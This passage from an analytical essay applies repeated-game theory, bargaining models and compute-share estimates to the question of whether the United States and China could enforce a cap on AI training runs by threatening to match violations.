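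Over each pair of months, retaliating brings the United States T + δS, while forgiving brings C + δC. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at most 0.37, whereas deterrence requires δ to be at least 0.37. A state patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat is thus too patient to carry it out. This conflict doesn't depend on the particular payoffs. By April China is complying again and will copy whatever it sees the United States do, so matching its old violation has the same consequences as cheating on a rival that never cheated.

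Game theorists call strategies "subgame perfect" if, at every point in the game, any threat they include would be worth carrying out when the moment came. With these payoffs, strict tit-for-tat fails this test at every discount factor. At exactly 0.37, the injured side loses nothing by retaliating for a single violation. But once both sides have broken the cap, under tit-for-tat they keep racing, and either would do better by returning to the cap first, even if they then just took turns breaking it. Retaliation makes more sense against a violation that is going to continue. If China kept exceeding the cap whatever the United States did, the United States would get 1.0 a month by racing and 0.6 by holding back alone, so it would want to race too.

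It can be hard to say when a violation of a compute cap has ended. A forbidden training run may end after three months, but the violator can go on using the model it produced. If the parties treat the model as a continuing violation until its owner deletes it or locks it away, the injured side still has a reason to respond.

### How a false alarm echoes

Inspectors will sometimes report a violation that didn't happen. They might misread a power meter, or mistake a cluster serving customers for one training a model. Suppose American inspectors wrongly conclude that China exceeded the cap in March. The United States exceeds its own cap in April, China sees a real violation and copies it in May, and the two governments keep taking turns exceeding their caps, just as they would after real cheating. Both are only following their rule, and one of them would have to depart from it to end the exchange.

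A second false alarm can lead both sides to exceed the cap every month. While the effects of the first last, the two sides take turns breaking the cap, one each month. If inspectors then wrongly accuse the side that is complying, both will exceed the cap the following month. After that, each sees a real violation every month, and tit-for-tat keeps them both racing until inspectors miss a violation or one side deliberately forgives one.

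How soon this happens depends on how often inspectors make false accusations. If they have a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each complying side, the first false alarm comes after about four years on average. The second, which locks in the race, takes about eight more years.

### Repairs to tit-for-tat

Unlike tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation is a threat that each side would carry out, because once both expect a race, neither gains by holding back alone. But one false alarm ends the agreement for good. With the same 1% error rate and a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the agreement is worth about 1.5 a month to each side instead of 2.5. That removes two-thirds of the gain over racing, even if nobody cheats. It is also hard to believe that the retaliation would be permanent. After a year of racing, both governments would be better off returning to the cap, and each would know that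 the other thought so too. If a violator expects talks to restore the agreement soon, the threat is much less of a deterrent.

A race for a fixed term seems more sensible. The agreement could lift the cap on both sides for a set number of months after a violation and then restore it. This threat is also credible, since neither side gains by holding back while the other races. If the response comes after one month of cheating, a month of racing is enough, provided δ is at least 0.47. A later response requires a longer race. A year of unanswered cheating brings the violator 12 × 0.7, or 8.4, more than compliance would. Each month of racing removes 1.5 of that gain, so at a monthly discount factor of 0.99 the race would have to last seven months. A false alarm would then put both sides through seven months of racing, which is a serious loss, but they would still have an agreement afterwards.

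Under contrite tit-for-tat, a side that broke the cap without provocation accepts one month of retaliation and does not answer it. This ends the cycle of retaliation. It also makes retaliation worth carrying out, because the injured side gets 3.2 in the month when it retaliates instead of the 2.5 it would get by forgiving. The violator accepts the penalty if it values a quick return to the agreement enough, which with these payoffs means a discount factor of at least 0.21. Deterring the violation in the first place still requires at least 0.37.

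Contrition is politically difficult because a government has to admit that it broke the rules and then let its rival train a larger model without responding. Beijing or Washington might do this if a company had exceeded the limit without permission, since the government could blame the company. After a false alarm, contrition fails unless both sides accept the same verdict. The accused government knows that it complied, so it regards the retaliation as the first violation and retaliates in turn. A joint inspectorate would solve this problem if both governments had agreed to accept its findings, including the mistaken ones, but that would require more trust than most rivals have.

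Under generous tit-for-tat, the injured side forgives some violations at random. If retaliation comes within a month and the discount factor is 0.99, it could overlook a little over 60% of apparent violations without making cheating profitable. At 60%, a false alarm would on average set off less than one act of retaliation before the exchange ended. If retaliation is slow, the injured side can forgive much less often, because the violator gains more before it comes. Generosity also doesn't change the injured side's incentives. Even if forgiving 60% of the time still deters cheating, the injured side would do better to forgive every time once its rival has returned to the cap, and the rival can work this out.

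The race for a fixed term looks the most suitable of these repairs for a treaty. Negotiators can write it down in advance, it does not require a confession, and it still works after an honest mistake.

### Agreements that end on a known date

All of these calculations depend on there always being another month. Suppose instead that a cap expires after 36 months and nothing either side does will affect what happens afterwards. In month 36 nobody can retaliate later, so both sides exceed the cap. Both governments know this in month 35, and since complying then won't secure compliance in month 36, they exceed the cap in month 35 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier month, so neither side ever complies.

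Slow retaliation makes this problem matter more in practice. If matching a violation takes a year, one that starts after month 24 goes unanswered for the rest of the 36-month agreement, and a government can see that without reasoning through all 36 steps.

Fearon attaches little importance to the complete unravelling, because it depends on both sides knowing exactly when the last round is and knowing that the other knows. If they are even slightly unsure, cooperation can survive for most of the game. This seems right for treaties, since governments can extend them and two great powers rarely stop dealing with each other when one ends. The risk of unravelling is still a reason to negotiate a renewal well before the old terms expire. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* concludes more broadly that players who can divide one large prisoner's dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain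 end usually should. For compute, this favours moving the ceiling in small steps, so that neither side gains much from a single violation.

An AI agreement may also have an unwritten end date. If both governments expected superintelligence to arrive in a particular year and settle their rivalry, that year would work like the last round, whatever duration the treaty set. Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive therefore helps an agreement somewhat.

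### Mutual racing is stable too

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to race no matter what, each does better by racing too, because it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. Racing by both sides is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing course alone, however much they care about the future. Gan finds the same in a model with paid monitoring. Even after two governments have accepted the terms of a pause and paid for the inspectors, it is still an equilibrium for both to race in secret.

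Many outcomes besides mutual restraint and mutual racing are also possible. Under the folk theorem, a result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it could secure against the worst the other could do. With these payoffs a state can always secure 1.0 by racing, so both sides could sustain an agreement at 2.5 each. They could also sustain a lopsided arrangement in which one side openly exceeds the cap every fourth month and the other puts up with it. The favoured side would average about 2.7 and the other about 2.0, which the other would still prefer to a race.

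So no one can predict from repeated play which of these patterns two governments will settle into. A treaty helps by giving them shared expectations of what each will do and what counts as a breach, but they have to agree on the treaty first.

### A long future makes the terms harder to settle

Before two states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and they usually want different versions. Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, modeled this problem. In his model there are two possible deals, each side prefers a different one, and they have no agreement until one side gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a violation by either side ends cooperation for good.

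When states value the future more, an agreement is easier to enforce, but its terms are harder to settle. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades gains a lot from better ones and loses little by waiting another year to get them. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, measured against having no agreement, and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. The same formula gives an average delay of two years at a 5% discount rate and five years at 2%. In other equilibria one side may give in at once, and states that can split the difference may settle sooner, so the model predicts long stalemates only some of the time.

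Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have favoured arms control, but they spent the 1950s building weapons. This was partly because they could not monitor an agreement before reconnaissance satellites, but Fearon thinks the larger obstacle was that American leaders expected better terms later. In a memo of June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

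An American official could say much the same about Chinese chips today. If the lead in compute is Washington's strongest bargaining advantage, an equal cap would give it up, and waiting looks better. Chinese officials could also prefer to wait if they expect domestic production to improve. Both governments might believe that a cap was enforceable and still go years without agreeing to one. But Fearon allows that an obvious solution can shorten the bargaining, and an equal limit on training runs is more obvious than, for example, a chip ratio of ten to one.

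Fearon shows that a lopsided deal is also harder to sustain between states that would lose equally from having no agreement, because the side with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If a chip ratio in favour of the leading states lowered China's payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.0, China's threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.55. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the leading states could take 22 months to answer a violation under the equal deal but less than 12 under the unequal one. A state that would suffer more from a race will tolerate worse terms, so the leading states' advantage in chips might allow some inequality, with the amount depending on how much China would lose in a race.

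Fearon warns that tit-for-tat can fail when a violation shifts the future balance of power, because the injured side may by then be too weak to retaliate effectively.

### Good compliance may mean shallow agreements

States keep most of their treaties despite little enforcement. In the 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this record that punishment hardly mattered. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended clearer rules, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. Two of them, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, warned that punishing small breaches could set off "a long echo of alternating retaliations", the same danger that false alarms pose for tit-for-tat.

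*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states usually comply with treaties but disputes that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. It gives the example of a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75% and finds that they make no more mistakes than orchestras elsewhere. Rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they have little reason to negotiate one that they expect everyone to break. If most treaties require roughly what states would have done anyway, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary.

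Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as the distance between what it requires and what states would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. A 5% cut needs only two periods of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, the deepest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37%, even if the punishment lasts for ever.

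They also reject the idea that a punishment should equal the offence. The violator must lose at least as much as it gained, and an equal response may take away less than that or much more. For compute, answering a forbidden run with a run of the same size is fair and easy to explain, but it isn't necessarily the right deterrent.

The history of arms control partly supports their argument. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at about the number the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and the United States, Japan and Italy all built ships over its limits. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments. When they created the World Trade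 Organization, they removed an accused country's power to block a ruling against it.

START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40%, looks like a counterexample. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might well have cut its forces anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their claim hard to test, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Fearon objects that if fear of cheating had kept the superpowers from deeper agreements that both badly wanted, their leaders should have been searching hard for better enforcement, and Downs and colleagues do not show that they were. He finds that in the 1950s, at least, many American officials preferred an arms race to the terms on offer.

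A compute cap could be shallow in the same way. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would barely constrain a developer like Anthropic, at least for now, since most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that to train. Both governments could keep to it for years without showing whether matching deters anything. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would make the agreement deep, and enforcing it would take a threat of much harsher retaliation.

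## How much would matching hurt a rival with its own chips?

If the caps lapsed, the United States and China could both train larger models. China would lose from larger American models and gain from its own. Matching deters China only if a race would leave it worse off overall than the caps do, which depends largely on how much compute each side could bring to the race. Gan's payoffs leave this out because they give two racing states equal control, but a race in 2026 would be very unequal.

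### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. The other 18% or so went to the rest of the world, including American allies, so the leading states together have at most nine times as much as China. The American share is also rising, and reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

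Most other estimates are similar. The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. A Chinese estimate is much closer to parity. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes the engineer Wu Hequan, who says China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States has 46%. Wu's figures probably cover all computing, including ordinary servers that are of little use for training AI.

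The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the median would be about a third of China's total compute. But even if China had twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the United States would have 3.6 times as much as China.

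### What each side could add

A year of racing at 2026 production rates would probably widen the gap. If 78% of Nvidia's output that year went to American data centres, the United States would gain about 18 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 880,000 are about 80% of China's domestic production, so all Chinese chipmakers together would add about 1.1 million. China could also get some foreign chips quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if Beijing let them all in, China's gain would rise to about 1.7 million, less than a tenth of the American gain.

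That comparison leaves out Google, which designs its own AI chip, the TPU. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. This is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

Huawei would struggle to speed up, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, the computing Nvidia's chips do per gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 times to nine times what Huawei's do. Multiplied together, these advantages give Nvidia a lead in computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. These figures leave out Huawei chips with foreign or lower-grade memory, which make up most of its 2026 output. The Council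 on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's.

Huawei's processors are also years behind. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last through 2030. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's immature software makes training harder still. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

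The leading states couldn't use all of their advantage as a threat, though, because a cap would hold back only part of it. Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower AI research because it would still have far more chips for running AI. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China. Under a cap on training runs alone, China would already face all that extra American AI, so the leading states could threaten only to train larger models. A cap on installed chips would hold back much more, so lifting it would be a bigger threat, but the threat would take longer to carry out because companies need time to make and install new chips.

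### How far ahead more compute puts a state

Parrack estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than the difference in compute because labs cannot divide research perfectly among many machines. On these numbers,

research speed ratio ≈ (compute ratio)^0.51,

which is close to a square root. If whole countries followed the same rule, ten times as much compute would make American research about 3.3 times as fast. In a year the United States would then make as much progress as China would in 39 months. If the two started level, the United States would finish 27 months ahead.

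Experience suggests a much smaller lead. The United States has received most of the world's new AI compute since 2022, yet Wang estimates that its labs are only six to nine months ahead of China's. One likely reason is that Chinese developers can learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can copy or steal its way to the frontier overnight. Matching would therefore hurt China more if American labs protected their models and methods well enough that the leading states could turn their extra compute into a lasting lead. Otherwise, China would soon share in whatever those states gained by exceeding the cap.

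### How Plan A would shrink the American lead

An agreement can itself change how much compute each side has. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario. Plan A holds back algorithms from about 2030 but lets countries keep building data centres. Forethought reports these shares of the world's AI compute:

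| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |

If the ratio fell at a steady rate, it would be about 4 to 1 in 2035. By Parrack's rule, the American advantage in research speed would drop from 3.3-fold before the deal to 1.3-fold in 2040. A year of racing from a level start would then put the United States four months ahead, compared with 27 before the deal. China would also have caught up in algorithms, because Plan A requires researchers to publish them.

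Other countries would matter much more by 2040. Before the deal, adding all of their compute to the American total increases the lead over China only from 10:1 to 11.5:1. In 2040, the leading states would have four times as much compute as China if every other country joined them, but only about half as much as the Chinese side if the others all joined China. The threat to resume a race would therefore depend on keeping allies, some of which might prefer to stay out of the race.

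Under Plan A, each country would store some compute where the other could not destroy it, with the stored amounts in the old ratio of 10 to 1. If the United States and China carried out the plan's punishment and destroyed each other's working data centres, only the stored chips would be left, and the United States would regain its 10 to 1 advantage. Matching would leave the working data centres intact, so the ratio would stay at 1.75 to 1.

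A race in 2040 would also be far more dangerous for both sides than one in 2030. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. These four tenfold increases would make it about 600 times faster, so a year of progress could take less than a day. A government that feared losing control of AI would therefore have even more reason to avoid a race, but the threat of one would have lost most of its power to deter a government that cared only about beating its rival.

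### Why matching loses force near parity

Gan's model can show this more precisely if each side's share of control in a race equals its share of the two countries' combined compute. Call China's share p. With Gan's 40% chance of catastrophe, China's payoff from a race is

R = 0.6 × (1 + 4p) − 0.8.

At 10 to 1, p is 1/11 and R is about 0. R rises to about 0.7 at 1.75 to 1 and to 1.0 at parity. If the two sides still share control equally under the caps, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to China in every case.

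Some governments may see no danger of catastrophe. For them, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 0.2, or 2.8, and a race is worth 1 + 4p − 0.8. The table shows how much China would lose by moving from mutual restraint to a race under each belief.

| Compute in the race | China's loss with Gan's risks of catastrophe | China's loss if it sees no such risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 in favour of the US | 2.5 | 2.2 |
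| 1.75 to 1 in favour of the US | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Parity | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 1 in favour of China | 1.1 | None (a gain of 0.1) |

Lifting the leading states' cap is a strong threat against a rival that makes its own chips but is far behind. The threat weakens as the rival catches up, and fastest if the rival thinks racing is safe. At parity, a rival that thinks so loses only the extra cost of racing. The monthly discount factor needed to deter it with a one-month response rises from just under 0.4 at 10 to 1 to 0.7 at parity, so the leading states would also have to answer a violation sooner.

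This is because the more chips the rival has, the more of the harm it can offset with its own progress. If the United States advanced and China held back, a Chinese government that sees no risk of catastrophe would have its payoff fall from 2.8 to 0.8, however many chips it had. If the two countries had equal numbers of chips, China could win back 1.4 of those two points by racing too. If the United States had ten times as many, China could win back nothing, because racing would take more from its payoff than its small share of control would add.

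These numbers are based on the assumption that control is proportional to compute, which is surely too simple. A slightly faster programme might gain all the control, in which case even a 1.75 to 1 advantage would frighten the side with less compute. Or both sides might reach the same abilities a few months apart, with neither gaining control. The small American lead of recent years gives some support to this second case, in which matching is a weaker threat.

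### Could China outbuild the leading states?

China may not stay behind in compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile, because constraints from the power grid, permitting and political opposition are tightening while China mobilises to catch up. Forethought thinks it very plausible that China's industrial advantage would leave it dominant if Plan A broke down. One commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, suggesting that by then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography while the United States ran short of power.

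Electricity seems to be a tighter limit for the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024 and 140 in China. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips from 2026, most of which are going to American data centres, would use about another 50 terawatt-hours a year if each drew 1,000 watts around the clock. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need only about 16 terawatt-hours a year if it used as much power as Horinger does, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's computing load will double to 351 megawatts by early 2028 while its computing power rises by about three-quarters, so China can evidently tolerate chips that need a lot of electricity.

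But spare electricity is of little use without chips, and China will be short of chips for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028. American companies are also spending far more. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. The four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, which is about as much each month as Alibaba plans to spend in three years.

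A race would probably also disrupt trade, and each side could hurt the other. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. But *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Beijing could withhold these to slow the American build-up, which would make matching less of a threat.

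The arguments that China will overtake are therefore mostly about the 2030s, but an AI agreement might well last that long. If China did pull ahead, the leading states could still threaten to exceed their cap if China exceeded its own, but a confident Chinese government might welcome the race. The leading states would then have more to lose than China from the end of the agreement, and Beijing could demand better terms for staying in it. A fixed ratio of installed chips could postpone this shift by preserving the American advantage, while Plan A would hasten it by letting China's share grow.

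### A rival that does not mind being behind

The threat to match also assumes that American progress would hurt China. Suppose Beijing wanted larger models for its factories and hospitals and did not care if the United States had them too. It might then exceed the cap without seeking a breakout. If the leading states matched the violation, China would keep its gains and lose nothing it valued. Matching deters only a rival that cares about its relative position or fears what the other side's AI might do.

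Some evidence suggests that China cares less than the United States about being first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers compete on measures of progress other than having the most advanced model, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. Chinese companies have also built large businesses with models that lag the American frontier by months. If Beijing finds that lag tolerable, a few more months will not worry it much. But Chinese companies may be making the best of a chip shortage, and their government could still want to lead. It is also unclear whether Beijing thinks it needs an agreement at all.

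China probably cares about some kinds of American progress. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence, so they presumably worry about American forces doing the same. The leading states could make matching more threatening by building military systems with the models they trained above the cap, although China might then see their response as an escalation.

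How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress stays steady, the side that is behind can reach the same abilities half a year later and may lose little more than some sales. If AI begins to automate its own development, the leader could make years of progress in those months. Chinese leaders who expect steady progress therefore have little to fear from matching, while those who expect AI to automate its own development could fear even a small American lead. How well the leading states' threat works depends partly on what Beijing believes about AI, which American officials cannot observe directly.

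## Can a violation be answered in time?

The threat of matching a violation deters a rival only if there is another round in which to respond, and a breakout that settled the contest would leave none. The state that broke out would receive T in every period from then on, worth T / (1 − δ), compared with C / (1 − δ) for keeping to the cap. Because T exceeds C, it would gain by breaking out however patient it was. Matching therefore depends on whether the injured side can respond soon enough, before the contest is settled.

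### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, define decisiveness precisely. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and each gives up some performance for safety. If they reach performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

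The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10, and more than 99% at m = 50.

Races usually become more dangerous as they become more decisive, because each state will sacrifice more safety for a little extra performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. It spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example is suggestive, but nobody can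 measure decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain the people involved sounded.

A state under a compute cap would be more tempted to violate it if it became more confident that a few months' lead would win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a leading and a lagging state, finds that a mutual pause is easier to keep stable when the winner's advantage is smaller and when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both conditions could disappear as AI improves.

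### A leader and a follower

Gan estimates how long the injured side has to respond. In the main example, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months when AI can already automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, its catch-up time is how long it takes to reach the leader's level.

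The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + c × gap.

Own research is what the follower discovers with its own chips and staff. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, and c is the fraction of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, c is 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader, so closing the last part of the gap depends on its own slow research. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

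The arithmetic is simpler if own research runs at a constant speed. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. Then

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is about 2 if diffusion starts out four times as large as the follower's own research. With no diffusion it is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from the forecasters behind Plan A. Nobody has measured the 81%, which is the value that makes those two figures consistent.

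The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader learns of the breakout within the window, it can resume while it is still ahead.

Gan assumes that being overtaken is decisive, which is debatable even within the model. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader's frozen level after a year. But the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it in the meantime, for example to gain a military advantage. If finishing first is all that matters, the leader could respond to this breakout more than two years late and still win.

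### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In Gan's game, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5. The same arithmetic gives 1.0 for a race (0.6 × 3 − 0.8). A state that holds back while the other side advances keeps no control, so it gets 0.6 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2).

Suppose inspectors have a probability q of discovering a breakout within the response window. If they do, the other side restarts and the violator gets the race payoff of 1.0. If they don't, it gets 3.2. Its expected payoff is 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), which is no better than the 2.5 it already has if

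q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

The same fraction gave the lowest workable discount factor in the repeated game, although the violator's loss there was delayed but certain, while here it is only a risk.

A one-in-three chance of detection seems a low requirement. If inspectors uncover a violation at an average rate of f findings per month, the probability that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−fw). With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough, so inspectors who took 31 months on average to discover a breakout would still deter one.

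However, a breakout attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence here means only that a violator expects to gain nothing on average. If the leading states had misjudged how much Beijing valued winning, they would probably find out too late. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

An agreement also requires that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout cost each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Each gains 1.5 by moving from a race to mutual restraint. Gan sets the cost of monitoring for each country at 27 times f, which limits f to 0.056 findings a month. On the first day, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs 0.86, leaving each country with a payoff of 1.64, still better than a race. But even if each spent the full 1.5, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

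The two requirements set a minimum length for the response window. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, inspections good enough to deter a breakout cost more than the agreement is worth. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are Gan's assumptions, so the direction of the results is more informative than the exact figures.

### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but companies keep adding chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. After two years a country has 16 times as much compute, so a secret programme launched then would do its own research four times as fast as one launched on the first day. Catch-up time falls by only about half, rather than three-quarters, because diffusion doesn't speed up.

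| Month when the breakout starts | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | What cooperation is worth after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window is shortest at month 18.9, when it lasts 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing, so both would refuse to pay. An inspection standard that is good enough at the start can also become too slow later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout, the leader has two months left to respond to one that began on the first day of the pause, but is too late to respond to one that began a year in.

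The table gives the last month in which Gan finds cooperation possible. That date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring and to how quickly the leader can restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

With half the cost and an immediate restart, monitoring is still affordable at month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the pause would end on schedule before a breakout could succeed. At the baseline cost, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Leading states that planned to match a breakout would therefore need chips, staff and a training plan ready in advance. If they had to manufacture more chips first, the delay would be much longer than a month or two.

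Gan solves the game separately for each review date and does not model a series of renewals between two governments. Repeated renewal might help, but if both governments could calculate that the agreement would fail in month 19, that month would act as a known last round. False alarms, which the model leaves out, would also make cooperation harder.

Compute growth shortens the window. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. This is a strong reason to cap installed chips as well as training runs, since a chip cap would slow or stop the growth and a cap on training runs alone would let it continue. Better algorithms could still shorten the window under a chip cap.

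Under Plan A, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it collapsed, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. They could use kill switches that the rival controls, or put new data centres in third countries where an attack would be less likely to start a war. A violator would lose the extra compute only after the other side had noticed the violation. Forethought objects that the violator would already have pulled ahead and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. The other side would therefore still need to detect a breakout early.

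### A rival with more research of its own

The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. It does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and it depends on diffusion for the rest of its progress. A chip-independent rival does more of its own research, so Gan models one by raising the follower's own research and lowering diffusion, while keeping the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed the same. The table's second column gives the compute that would support each level of research under the model's square-root rule.

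| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Compute, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month of cooperation at the baseline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 | Never |

With a seventh to a ninth of American compute, China would fall between the second and third rows. The leading states would have roughly eight or nine months to respond at the start of a pause, and at the baseline cost the agreement would fail within eight months. This placement is rough because Chinese chips are harder to train on than American ones and nobody knows how much Chinese progress comes from diffusion.

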